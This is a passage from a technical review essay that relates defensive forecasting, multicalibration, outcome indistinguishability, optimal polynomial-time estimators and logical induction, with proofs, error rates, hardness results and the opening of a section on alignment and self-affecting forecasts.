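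A trader can earn this total by buying one share of "today's outcome is 1" on every even day. Each share costs 50 cents and pays $1, so the trader gains n/4 dollars over n days, or $250 over 1,000 days. Each share pays out before the next purchase, so the trader never has more than 50 cents at risk. Because its profit also grows without limit, the trader exploits the prices. Sceptic can make the same bet for the same profit.

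Dividing the total by the number of even days, n/2, gives 0.5, the average error on the even-day group, which multiaccuracy limits to α. Dividing it by n gives 1/4, the advantage of the distinguisher that outputs 1 when the day is even and the outcome is 1. This distinguisher outputs 1 on half of the real days but only a quarter of the simulated ones. The average error for K29's even-day feature is also 1/4. If K29 had made the forecasts, using this feature and the constant 1, that error after 1,000 days would be at most √2/√1,000, or about 0.045.

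All the theories therefore reject this forecaster because of the same sum, which they divide by different numbers.

### From K29 to outcome indistinguishability

A short lemma by Perdomo and Recht connects defensive forecasting to outcome indistinguishability. It concerns any function f(x, p, y) that assigns a number to a round's context, forecast and outcome. A distinguisher is one example, and a loss function is another. The function has to satisfy one condition, which is that changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes f by a fixed combination of K29's features:

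f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0) = ⟨v, Φ(x, p)⟩ for some fixed vector v.

Suppose that the vector of average errors, R_T/T, has length at most C/√T, as K29 guarantees with C = M. Now replace every real outcome y_t with the toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p_t. According to the lemma, the average of f over the real rounds differs from its expected average over the simulated ones by at most

C‖v‖/√T.

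The proof uses the fact that y is always 0 or 1, which means that f is a straight line in y:

f(x, p, y) = f(x, p, 0) + y × [f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)].

In the simulated round, y has the expected value p. Subtracting the simulated version from the real one removes f(x, p, 0) and leaves

(y − p) × [f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)] = (y − p)⟨v, Φ(x, p)⟩.

The average of this over all rounds is ⟨v, R_T/T⟩. The inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, which gives the bound.

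We can check this on K29's first six days with the alternating sequence, when it forecast 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The distinguisher for 1s on even days outputs 1 on three real days. The even-day forecasts were 0, 1 and 1, so it outputs 1 on two simulated days. Divided by six days, the difference is 1/6, which equals the average error of the even-day feature. The distinguisher for 1s on odd days outputs 1 on no real days and two simulated days, a difference of 1/3. It uses the combination "constant minus even-day", so its v is (1, −1) and its bound is √2 times larger.

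Conversely, if f is y times one of the features, then f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0) is that feature, and the gap between the real and simulated averages is the feature's average error. Having small average errors on the features is therefore equivalent, up to the factor ‖v‖, to indistinguishability for functions built from them. The batch formula for a distinguisher's advantage contains the same difference, but averages over people instead of rounds.

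The simulation replaces only the outcomes and keeps the original contexts and forecasts, although K29 would have made different forecasts if the earlier outcomes had been different. So the lemma doesn't apply to a distinguisher that reads an entire simulated history in which the forecasts depend on the simulated outcomes.

K29's features must also vary continuously with the forecast, while multicalibration uses slices with sharp edges. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, remove this restriction by randomising a version of K29*. Their algorithm accepts any kernel, continuous or not. For every test f that the kernel can represent, it guarantees that

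|expected sum of (y_t − p_t) f(x_t, p_t)| ≤ B‖f‖√T,

where ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is for this kernel, and B² is the largest value the kernel takes when it compares a round with itself. If each test picks out one group and one narrow range of forecasts, this is online multicalibration.

In their application, a professional network forecasts whether two members will form a link. The tests can pick out pairs of demographic groups or depend on how many contacts the two members share. They can even include the output of a neural network that takes the whole network of contacts as input.

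The sum in this guarantee is also the profit of a Sceptic who buys f(x_t, p_t) tickets in each round. Online outcome indistinguishability therefore requires that no Sceptic in the class can keep making money at a steady rate. In this setting, one algorithm satisfies the definitions of both defensive forecasting and multicalibration.

### From logical sentences to sequences

Another theorem, in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), connects defensive forecasting to logical induction. Kosoy adapts logical induction to sequences of observations and notes that defensive forecasting uses similar ideas. At every step, the forecaster now announces a distribution μ over all the infinite sequences that could continue the record, not just a probability for the next outcome.

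A gambler responds with a bet β(μ, x), which is the amount a ticket pays if the full sequence turns out to be x. The ticket's price is its expected value under μ, so the gambler gains

β(μ, x) − (expected value of β under μ).

The gambler's bet can depend on the forecast, but only continuously. Kosoy says that a forecaster dominates a gambler if, on every sequence, the gambler can make unlimited gains only by risking unlimited losses. Logical induction imposes the same condition on traders.

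The main lemma is that for every bet there is a forecast μ that puts all its probability on the sequences for which the bet pays most. The price of the ticket then equals its highest possible payoff, so the gambler can't gain. Kosoy proves the lemma with the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, an extension of Brouwer's theorem in which each input leads to a convex set of outputs. Brouwer's theorem isn't enough because several sequences may tie for the highest payoff, and the probability can be divided among them in many ways. For each μ, the set contains every distribution that puts all its probability on the best-paying sequences, and a fixed point is a μ that belongs to its own set.

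With a single binary outcome, the lemma reduces to the original theorem of defensive forecasting. Let the ticket pay S(p) × y, where p is the forecast. If S(p) is positive, the ticket pays most when y = 1, so p must be 1. If S(p) is negative, p must be 0. If S(p) is 0, the ticket pays nothing and p doesn't need to change. The earlier proof, which used the intermediate value theorem, had the same three cases.

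Kosoy then handles an infinite list of gamblers the way logical induction handles traders. Kosoy makes a copy of each gambler for every whole-number budget b, gives that copy weight 1/b³, and gives the successive gamblers weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the combined weighted loss is at most π⁴/36, or about 2.7. Kosoy concludes that for any such list, some forecaster dominates every gambler on it.

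The paper uses this theorem to forecast a world that is only partly predictable. Suppose observations come in pairs, and the second in each pair always repeats the first. Nothing is known about the first, and an opponent who sees the forecasts may even choose it. Kosoy calls a partial description like this an incomplete model and proves that the forecasts come to agree with every true model on the list. In the example, the forecast probability that the second observation repeats the first tends to 1. If the forecasts kept disagreeing with the model, a gambler who knew only that model could profit without limit. The gambler would bet when the expected gain was a large enough fraction of the amount at risk, and would wait until earlier bets were nearly settled before betting again.

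The same construction covers logic. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, starts with a space of possible worlds and a shrinking sequence of subsets X₀ ⊇ X₁ ⊇ X₂ ⊇ …, where Xₙ contains the worlds still possible on day n. For forecasting observations, these are all the sequences that begin with the observations so far, and for pricing sentences, they are the plausible worlds of logical induction. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of traders, there are prices that none of them can exploit.

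Kosoy's theorem is the best evidence that logical induction and defensive forecasting are one result, because it implies the existence claims of both. But it doesn't imply everything in the original papers. Kosoy deliberately ignores computation, so the theorem shows that suitable prices exist without giving a program that finds them. Finding them with a program was the main achievement of logical induction.

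### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Researchers at MIRI also developed a theory that looks much more like multicalibration. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a bet on whether the number on a passing car's license plate, 7614829, is prime. Someone who can't factor it in their head can still use the frequency of primes of that size and check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. This gives a probability between a fifth and a quarter. (The number is 271 × 28,099.)

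The theory considers a random question x from a population, such as all numbers of a given length, rather than a single number. Let y be the right answer, 0 or 1. An estimator P is a program that gives a probability P(x) in polynomial time. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably lower average squared error. Whether a difference in error is noticeable depends on how it behaves as the questions get longer, and Kosoy considers several definitions.

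Kosoy also defines a related condition. For every polynomial-time test S,

|average of (P(x) − y) × S(x)|

must be small. If S is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is multiaccuracy, except that each group's error counts in proportion to the group's size. The test class contains everything that a polynomial-time program can compute.

Kosoy proves that, under suitable assumptions, each condition implies the other. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that for some test S, with values between −1 and 1, the average of (y − P)S is δ. Replacing P with P + δS changes the average squared error by

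−2δ² + δ² × (average of S²) ≤ −δ².

This correction is the patch used in multicalibration. If no efficient program can lower the squared error by more than ε, then δ is at most √ε in absolute value. For example, if ε is 0.0001, every weighted error is at most 0.01 in absolute value. The corrected program has to know δ, and Kosoy's theorem for this direction allows programs some "advice", a short string given to them for each size of question.

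In the other direction, let Q be any competing program. Then

(y − Q)² = (y − P)² + 2(y − P)(P − Q) + (P − Q)².

P − Q is an efficient test, so the middle term averages to almost 0. The last term is never negative, so Q can't be noticeably better than P.

Optimal estimators, which date from the year before the first multicalibration paper, are therefore a batch relative of multiaccuracy, though they are closer to multicalibration. The estimator runs in polynomial time, so a test can run it too and select only the questions with estimates near, say, 0.7. Kosoy proves a calibration theorem of this kind for ranges of estimates that aren't too rare.

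The most important difference is that the estimator must be as efficient as its tests. A multicalibrated predictor can be more complicated than any of the groups it has to satisfy, and two such predictors can disagree widely. Optimal estimators of the same quantity must nearly agree. If P₁ and P₂ both pass every efficient test, then so does their difference, used as a test against each of them:

average of (P₁ − P₂)² = average of (P₁ − y)(P₁ − P₂) − average of (P₂ − y)(P₁ − P₂) ≈ 0.

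Requiring this much makes it harder to prove that an estimator exists. If the definition of a small error is loose enough and the estimator gets enough advice, every problem has an estimator, because the advice can contain the best short program. Without advice, Kosoy proves existence for problems where a program can efficiently generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates its own sample, tries every short program on it, and uses the one with the lowest squared error.

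### Late outcomes and missing outcomes

K29 can cancel an error only once the outcome is known. If it makes a forecast every day but each outcome takes a year to arrive, the formula for the next forecast contains a year of unknown errors. For an undecidable sentence, no outcome ever arrives. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability have the same problem, because both definitions include the outcome y.

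Logical induction gets around this by valuing bets in plausible worlds, but when answers come late, its average errors are guaranteed only to come close to 0 again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that they converge to 0 when answers come promptly. The weights in that theorem can depend on the sentence and, continuously, on its price, so they can pick out a group and a range of forecasts together. The theorem therefore gives an asymptotic form of online multicalibration in which the forecast ranges have gradual edges.

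Kosoy's shrinking sets extend the existence theorem of defensive forecasting to outcomes that arrive late or never. The link to multicalibration is only an analogy. One could imagine auditing forecasts in every plausible world, but if the average error differs from world to world, one can't tell which way to correct a forecast.

### Coherence between sentences

Logical induction allows bets on combinations of sentences, such as φ together with its negation. Multicalibration has no equivalent test because it covers only one outcome per person.

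If we train several predictors, their forecasts will still be partly coherent. Suppose one forecasts whether borrowers will repay in full, another whether they will repay only in part, and a third whether they will repay anything. The third outcome is always the sum of the first two. If all three predictors are multiaccurate with tolerance α, the average of the third forecast in every group is within 3α of the sum of the other two averages. The forecasts for a single borrower can be incoherent, though, such as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9.

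Optimal estimators do better, because their probabilities add up for almost every question. If P₁ and P₂ are optimal estimators for two events that can't both happen, then P₁ + P₂ passes every test for the event that one or the other happens. Any other optimal estimator for that event must be close to P₁ + P₂ on average.

Logical inductors satisfy all the laws of probability across infinitely many sentences, but only in the limit. On any day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives positive prices to only finitely many sentences, so φ and "not φ" can both have price 0. In Kosoy's version, the prices come from a single distribution over truth assignments, so the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to exactly 1 from the first day. For this property, a theorem connects logical induction to sequence forecasting, but only elementary arithmetic about averages connects logical induction to multicalibration.

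### Bounded wealth and average error

Limiting a trader's gains is stricter than making the average error tend to 0. Suppose every outcome is 1, and the forecaster says 1 on every day except days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it says 0.5. After a million days it has made 1,000 such errors, and its average error is 0.0005. The average tends to 0, so the forecaster meets the standard that K29 guarantees. But a trader who buys a share on each of those 1,000 days has made 500 dollars. The forecaster isn't a logical inductor, because the trader's gains will keep growing without limit while the trader never risks more than 50 cents.

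The reverse implication does hold if answers arrive promptly, because a lasting average error would let a trader grow rich, as in the earlier betting proof of calibration.

The difference also exists within defensive forecasting. In the original theorem Sceptic's capital never rises, but with K29 a test's total profit can grow in proportion to √T. A batch predictor's error may stay at its tolerance α forever. If α is 0.01, someone betting against it on members of one group could gain a cent per person for as long as people kept arriving.

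### Infinitely many tests

Logical induction defends against every efficient trader, while a user of multicalibration chooses a fixed collection of groups. This looks like a large difference, but K29 can also handle an infinite list of continuous tests. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be tests with values between −1 and 1. Give K29 the features f₁/2, f₂/4, f₃/8 and so on, and introduce the kth feature on day k so that each day's calculation is finite. The squares of these features add up to at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3, so M is about 0.58. To recover the kth test we have to multiply its feature by 2^k, and the lemma of Perdomo and Recht then limits the test's average error to

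0.58 × 2^k/√T.

This tends to 0 for every fixed k. The list could contain all efficient continuous tests, enumerated as in logical induction. K29 would then make each test's average error tend to 0, though it would still allow unlimited profits. The powers of 2 serve the same purpose as in logical induction's trading firm, where later traders also get weaker guarantees. ‖f‖ has a similar role in the bound of Dwork and colleagues.

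The difference is more serious in the batch setting. If the collection contains every polynomial-time group and the predictor must also run in polynomial time, the question is again whether an optimal estimator exists, which depends on the conditions described earlier.

### One sequence and a whole population

A forecaster that works on every sequence also works on people drawn at random from a population. Research on online methods for multicalibration has proved that running such a forecaster once through a sample gives a predictor for the whole population. The converse does not hold in general, because a batch predictor can fail once new cases stop resembling the sample.

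Logical induction doesn't fit the population setting so easily. Its theorems usually concern a sequence with one sentence per day, such as "the nth digit on the list is a 7". To treat this as an estimation problem, we would let n be the size of the question, with only one question of each size. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator without advice for such a problem must be almost perfect.

One competing program always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so for each n, one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both of them at every large n, which means it must be nearly right every time. If there is no efficient way to work out the answers, no optimal estimator exists.

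A probability of 10% can be optimal only if each size has many questions, so that "always 0" and "always 1" both make mistakes at every size. Kosoy gives a similar example from cryptography, in which an efficient program can do no better than answer 0.5 every time. A logical inductor can give a probability of 10% even with one sentence per day, because the standard it must meet adds up each trader's gains and losses over the whole sequence. A trader that always bets against a 7 wins on about nine days out of ten, but at a price of 10% the loss on the other day cancels the gains.

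## Finite-time guarantees, running time and hardness

The definition of a logical inductor rules out unlimited gains by a trader, but it doesn't limit how large finite gains can be or how long the inductor can take to stop them. The theories differ most over whether such a guarantee is worth much. Kosoy debated this question online with Rob, a critic of logical induction.

### The argument over guarantees in the limit

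Rob argued that the definition discards all information about speed. For any one trader, there is a day after which the prices are nearly right by that trader's test, but there may be no day on which they are nearly right by every trader's test. The algorithm has brought in only finitely many traders by any day, and the definition allows them to join in any order, so the first useful one could come after a trillion useless ones.

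If the algorithm were changed to stop adding traders after some number far too large to write in ordinary notation, it would no longer be a logical inductor and would lose its guarantees, but nobody alive would ever see a different price. Rob concluded that the guarantees give no reason to expect good prices in practice. Rob compared this to two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope to approach the crossing, while the other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close as you like, but only Newton's method is useful in practice.

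Kosoy replied that some delay is unavoidable. If two theories predict the same observations for a million days, nobody can tell which is right until those days have passed. Bayesian reasoners also take longer to find the truth if they initially thought it unlikely, and a classic paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on how Bayesians come to agree gives no convergence rates either. Kosoy also thought the comparison with fractions unfair, because it is obvious that some fraction lies close to the crossing, but not obvious that any forecaster can withstand every trader.

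Kosoy then gave a bound that holds at any finite time. It applies to the forecaster from *Forecasting using incomplete models*, which defends against a weighted mixture of gamblers, with a copy of each gambler for every budget. Let ξ(k) be the weight of gambler k, and let ζ(c) be the share of that weight that goes to the copy with a budget of c dollars. The weights add up to 1, and so do the shares. If gambler k's possible losses have stayed below b dollars so far, its possible gains so far are at most

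(sum of c × ζ(c) over all budgets c) / (ξ(k) × sum of ζ(c) over budgets c above b).

The numerator is the average budget, and the denominator is the weight of the copies of gambler k whose budgets never run out. The forecaster ensures that the mixture as a whole never gains, so the winning copies can gain only what the other copies lose, which is at most the average budget. The copies of k whose budgets never run out make exactly the same bets as k, so k's gains multiplied by their weight can't exceed the average budget.

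For example, if half of each gambler's weight goes to a budget of 1 dollar, a quarter to 2 dollars, an eighth to 3 dollars and so on, the average budget is 2 dollars, and half of the weight goes to budgets above 1 dollar. A gambler with a weight of 0.001 whose losses stay below 1 dollar can then gain at most 2/(0.001 × 0.5) = 4,000 dollars. If it gains 10 cents each time it catches the forecaster in a certain kind of mistake, it can do so at most 40,000 times.

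As Kosoy acknowledged, this limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. It resembles the limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, except that here the user can choose the weights. Kosoy suggested giving more weight to traders with shorter programs, as in Solomonoff's theory.

A small weight does less harm than these figures suggest if the gambler can reinvest its winnings. A gambler with a 20-bit program would have a weight of about one in a million, which limits its gains to about 4 million dollars. But the calibration bet from the forecasting game makes capital grow exponentially while a bias lasts, so the error bound depends on this limit only through its logarithm, which is about 15. If answers arrive promptly, 10,000 forecasts are enough to bring the average error that this gambler bets on below about 0.08, or below about 0.11 for a gambler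 with a 40-bit program.

Rob promised to think about the bound, but he also objected that the published theorems rely on having all the efficient traders. If a forecaster handles only the first N, only finitely many of the infinitely many results still hold, and someone would have to work out which. Kosoy answered that each result needs only a few traders. Provability induction, for instance, uses one trader for each sequence of theorems and each tolerance, so it still holds for a given sequence to within a given tolerance if the corresponding trader is among the first N.

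Rob and Kosoy came closest to agreeing on how to order the traders. Rob pointed to structural risk minimisation, a statistical method for choosing between simple and complicated classes of models. Its ordering of the classes has a mathematical justification, because complicated classes need more data and the formula for the error includes this effect. Rob wanted a similar result for a particular ordering of traders. Kosoy agreed that this would be valuable, but didn't know whether ordering traders by program length would give similar prices in different programming languages.

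Rob seems right about the definition, since a logical inductor's prices can be nonsense on any finite number of days. Kosoy's bound shows that the algorithm does better than the definition requires. But the bound depends on the weights, and nobody had proposed a particular set of traders and worked out what the forecaster would achieve against them. The other theories start from a chosen set of tests, and their results give explicit rates.

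### Rates for online forecasts

K29 keeps the total error on its features below M√T after T rounds, where M is the largest Euclidean length of the feature vector. With M = 1, the average error after a million rounds is at most 0.001. But a million features with values between −1 and 1 can make M as large as 1,000, and the bound on the average error then takes 100 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a more general method. In each round, a learning algorithm proposes a mixture of the tests, based on which ones have detected errors so far. The forecaster then chooses a forecast, at random if necessary, so that the mixture gains nothing on average, whatever the outcome. The learner's total gain is therefore never positive. Its regret is the total gain of the best single test in hindsight minus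 the learner's own, so no test can have a total error larger than the regret.

Any learner with low regret works. A standard one raises a test's weight exponentially as its gains grow, and with N tests its regret over T rounds is at most √(2T ln N). For a million tests and their opposites, this limits the average error after 10,000 rounds to about 0.054. K29's general bound guarantees an error that low only after more than 300 million rounds.

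A different choice of learner gives K29 itself. Farina and Perdomo also use learners designed for delayed or partly hidden outcomes to obtain the first online multicalibration algorithms for those settings. These algorithms help with outcomes that arrive late, which were a difficulty for K29, but not with sentences that no proof will ever settle.

**Calibration.** Ordinary calibration is harder because it adds up the absolute errors at every forecast value used. The classical rate follows from Hart's minimax proof, in which the forecaster knows the chance of a 1 and rounds it to one of m values. Over T rounds, rounding adds a total error of at most T/m. Each value is used about T/m times, so random variation in the outcomes adds an error of about √(T/m) per value, or √(mT) in total. The two totals both equal T^(2/3) when m is T^(1/3). For a million rounds, that gives 100 forecast values and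 a total error on the order of 10,000.

Nobody improved on T^(2/3) for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues did so in 2025 by making forecasts that are deliberately slightly wrong. Suppose that 1s have been too common after forecasts of 0.60, and the next outcome has a 0.59 chance of being 1. If the forecaster says 0.60 anyway, the expected error is in the opposite direction and cancels a little of the earlier excess.

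They analyse this trick as a game on a row of cells, each standing for a small range of forecasts. A plus in a cell means 1s have been too common after those forecasts, and a minus means they have been too rare. One player picks an empty cell. The other may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, then puts a sign in it. The erased signs stand for errors that deliberately wrong forecasts could cancel. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the lower the calibration error.

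Dagan and colleagues didn't work out how far below 2/3 the exponent falls. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a simpler strategy for the game, which gives an exponent of 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors, that reduces the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500. Their forecaster, like Hart's, comes from the minimax theorem, which doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time forecaster that also beats T^(2/3), by an unspecified amount. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error below the order of T^0.54389, or about 1,800 over a million rounds, so the best possible exponent is between 0.54389 and 0.662942288.

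**Smooth calibration** uses only tests that change gradually with the forecast, and forecasters can keep the total error over T rounds to the order of √T. Ji and Gu (2026), with help from GPT-6 Astra, prove in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that this is the best possible rate. The proof can't simply use fair coin tosses as the outcomes, because the forecaster could then cancel past errors with forecasts very slightly above or below 0.5, which add little calibration error.

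If 1s have been more common than forecast, their adversary makes another 1 more likely. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, an excess of 20 raises the chance of a 1 to 0.65. To reduce the excess, the forecaster has to forecast more than 0.65, which is too high. By the same argument, low forecasts are too low when 1s have been less common than forecast. A smooth test can detect this pattern. If the forecaster doesn't reduce the excess, it eventually drifts to √T/3. The adversary then makes every remaining outcome a 1, so the excess can't shrink. Either way, the expected error is at least 9√T/155.

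**Multicalibration.** Known algorithms for online multicalibration achieve an error of T^(2/3) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors in T and the number of groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that this is essentially optimal if groups can depend on the forecast, even when there are only three. In the proof, the forecaster learns the true chance of a 1 in every round, which cycles through about T^(1/3) different values. The three groups are the rounds in which the forecast is too high by more than a small margin, those in which it is too low by more than that margin, and the rest.

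In a million rounds, about 100 different chances each come up 10,000 times. If the forecaster always announces the true chance, luck leaves an error of about 40 at each value, or 4,000 in total, all of it in the third group. If the forecaster moves the forecast away from the true chance in some rounds to cancel these errors, as Dagan and colleagues do, those rounds fall into the first two groups. The expected errors within each of these groups all have the same sign, so they can't cancel.

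Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than calibration, except when the number of groups is fixed and the groups depend only on the context. In that case, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for every combination of groups. Ten groups need at most 1,024 copies, which affects the constant but not the exponent. If the number of groups grows with T, even as slowly as the cube of log T, the T^(2/3) lower bound applies again, up to logarithmic factors.

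| Requirement | Total error a forecaster can guarantee | Total error an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of continuous tests (K29) | √T | Depends on the tests |
| Smooth calibration | √T | √T |
| Calibration | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| Multicalibration, with groups that depend on the forecast | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

(The table leaves out constants and logarithms.)

The √T and T^(2/3) rates are consistent with each other. Adding up absolute errors over m forecast values is like letting a test choose a plus or minus sign for each value, which gives N = 2^m tests, or 2^100 for 100 values. Since ln N is about 0.7m, the regret bound √(2T ln N) grows like √(mT), which is the error due to chance in the classical argument.

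The rates also depend on how one measures the error. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, square the average error at each forecast value before summing, and obtain a total of about T^(1/3). This implies the usual T^(2/3) for absolute errors. Their algorithm calls a learning algorithm instead of checking every group.

The table has no row for logical induction because no computable function bounds how long each theorem's price takes to approach 1.

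### How hard outcome indistinguishability is

These rates are measured in rounds, not computing time. For outcome indistinguishability, the main obstacle is the size of the predictor. If each distinguisher is a circuit of size s and the tolerance is ε, Dwork and colleagues obtain a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² when distinguishers see at most the forecast for the person in question. If distinguishers can also make q queries about other people, the size becomes s × q^O(1/ε²), where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². When polynomial-time distinguishers can read the predictor's code, the exponent in the size bound grows exponentially in 1/ε².

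Dwork and colleagues prove that when distinguishers can query the predictor, the predictor sometimes has to take far longer to run than any of them. The proof uses k-cliques, which in a social network are sets of k people who are all friends with one another. The fastest known ways of counting k-cliques become very slow as k grows, but the count is easy to get from correct counts of slightly smaller cliques. For example, the number of triangles that include Ann is the number of friendships among Ann's friends. In general, one can count the (k − 1)-cliques among each person's friends, add up the results and divide by k, since the sum includes every k-clique k times.

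The proof uses a population of puzzles divided into k equal parts. Each puzzle in part j is a yes-or-no question about the number of j-cliques in some network, and the real outcome is the correct answer. A distinguisher for part j checks whether the outcome it receives is correct. It queries the predictor about the (j − 1)-cliques among each node's neighbors instead of counting j-cliques itself. If the predictor is right about part j − 1, these answers are reliable and the distinguisher will detect mistakes in part j. By induction, the predictor has to be right about nearly all puzzles in every part, including those about k-cliques. Because it may still be wrong about a few, the distinguisher converts each query into several random ones and combines the answers.

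For networks of d people, each distinguisher makes about d queries and takes about d³ steps, regardless of k. The predictor must do almost as much work as it takes to count k-cliques. With 100 people and k = 30, a distinguisher needs about a million steps, up to logarithmic factors, while the predictor needs around 10^45 steps if the fastest known method of counting cliques can't be improved. The proof sets ε to 1/(100k), so the tolerance in this example is 1/3,000.

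The theorem assumes that counting k-cliques in a network of n people takes at least n^(αk) steps for some fixed α above 0, even with randomised algorithms. Computer scientists used to have a good reason to believe this, because it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables.

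In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their algorithms take time 2^O(n log log n/√log n) (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithms also count solutions, so they refute the version for counting problems too.

The clique assumption has therefore lost its main support, but refuting the hypothesis that implied it does not refute the assumption itself. The assumption would fail if the exponent for counting k-cliques could grow more slowly than k, for example like √k. According to Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, the fastest known method for networks takes about n^(0.75k) steps, so the exponent is still proportional to k. Fischer's algorithm refutes a related hypothesis about groups of three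 or more people instead of pairs, but it also reduces the exponent only by a constant factor. Conjectures about the exact exponent look much less safe after these results, but the theorem of Dwork and colleagues doesn't need one.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two more well-known hypotheses in the same month, but the theorem doesn't use either of them. One was about how quickly one can find three numbers that add up to 0, and the other was about how quickly one can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

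Researchers have already proposed replacements for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which still allows small savings in the exponent, such as dividing it by log n. The old argument for the clique assumption fails if such savings are possible. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses a proposal by Szeider that fits better. Szeider's hypothesis is that deciding whether a k by k grid of people contains a clique with one person from each row takes at least about 2^(αk log k) steps for some fixed α. This would also rule out exponents that grow more slowly than k for ordinary cliques. If it also holds for randomised algorithms, it would support the assumption that Dwork and colleagues need. But Szeider proposed it because the new algorithms aren't known to refute it, which is only weak evidence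 that it is true.

Dwork and colleagues also give a second lower bound under a much safer assumption, that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time, even by a randomized algorithm. The new 3-SAT algorithms take much longer than polynomial time, so they don't contradict that assumption. This bound is weaker, though, because the tolerance has to shrink as the files get longer, and generating the outcomes may take exponential time.

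The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is itself an asymptotic result. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that Anthropic's method and a broad family of variations on it gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Rob's complaint about logical induction applies here too, because a statement can be true of all sufficiently large inputs and make no difference to any input that anyone could write down.

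### A logical inductor for a small set of traders

Choosing a finite number of traders in advance, say 1,000, avoids the problem of ordering infinitely many. If each can lose at most 1 dollar in any plausible world, the algorithm can keep their combined net gain to at most 1 dollar, as it does for the trading firm. Any one trader can then gain at most 1,000 dollars, even if the other 999 lose 1 dollar each. This limit applies on every day from the first, in every world plausible on that day.

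For some properties the limit is very strong. Suppose one of the traders buys 10,000 shares each of φ and "not φ" whenever their prices add up to less than 0.9, and gradually fewer as the total rises to 0.95. A pair of shares is worth exactly 1 dollar in every plausible world, so the trader risks nothing. If the total were ever below 0.9, the trader would make more than 1,000 dollars in one day, which is impossible. The prices of φ and "not φ" therefore add up to at least 0.9 from the first day.

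Provability induction takes longer because its trader has to wait for proofs. Suppose a trader works through a list of theorems, staking all its capital on the next one whenever the price is below 0.9 and waiting for the proof before betting again. Each bet increases its capital by at least a ninth. Starting with a dollar, it would have more than 1,001 dollars after 66 bets, so it can make at most 65. With a million traders instead of 1,000, the limit is 131 bets. Waiting for 65 proofs takes about two months if each takes a day, but if each takes a year, the forecaster could go on underpricing theorems for decades.

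Such a forecaster would guarantee nothing about patterns that none of its traders looks for. It would also have to solve two computing problems every day. The first is finding the prices. For a single new sentence, repeatedly halving the interval of possible prices works, as it does for K29. For ten sentences at once, trying 100 prices for each would mean checking 10^20 combinations. The method of Farina and Perdomo is much faster, because its running time grows only with the logarithm of the precision. But it draws the prices at random, and it limits only the traders' average gain over possible draws. A sentence about its own price can be true or false depending on the draw, so the method can't protect the forecaster against bets on such sentences.

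The second problem is checking that no trader has risked more than its dollar, which means finding the plausible world in which its holdings are worth least. In general, this is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Checking every combination of true and false means checking about a million cases for a trader with bets on 20 unsettled sentences, and about 10^30 for one with bets on 100. Limiting every trader to 20 unsettled sentences would make the check feasible, but would exclude strategies that need bets on more than 20 at once.

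## What joining the results could have offered AI alignment

MIRI's researchers studied logical uncertainty because they expected advanced AI systems to reason about programs that are too slow to run, including their own code. Alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend, raises other questions about forecasts. A forecast may affect its own outcome, people may have to judge answers that they can't check, and a person and a model may disagree. Researchers have since proved theorems on all three, mostly using multicalibration or outcome indistinguishability. One of the proofs also uses defensive forecasting. None of the proofs uses logical induction, although logical induction deals with some of the same problems.

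### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5 is an artificial example of a forecast that affects its outcome, but ordinary examples are common. If a school predicts that a student will drop out and gives them extra help, the student may graduate and make the forecast look wrong. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true.

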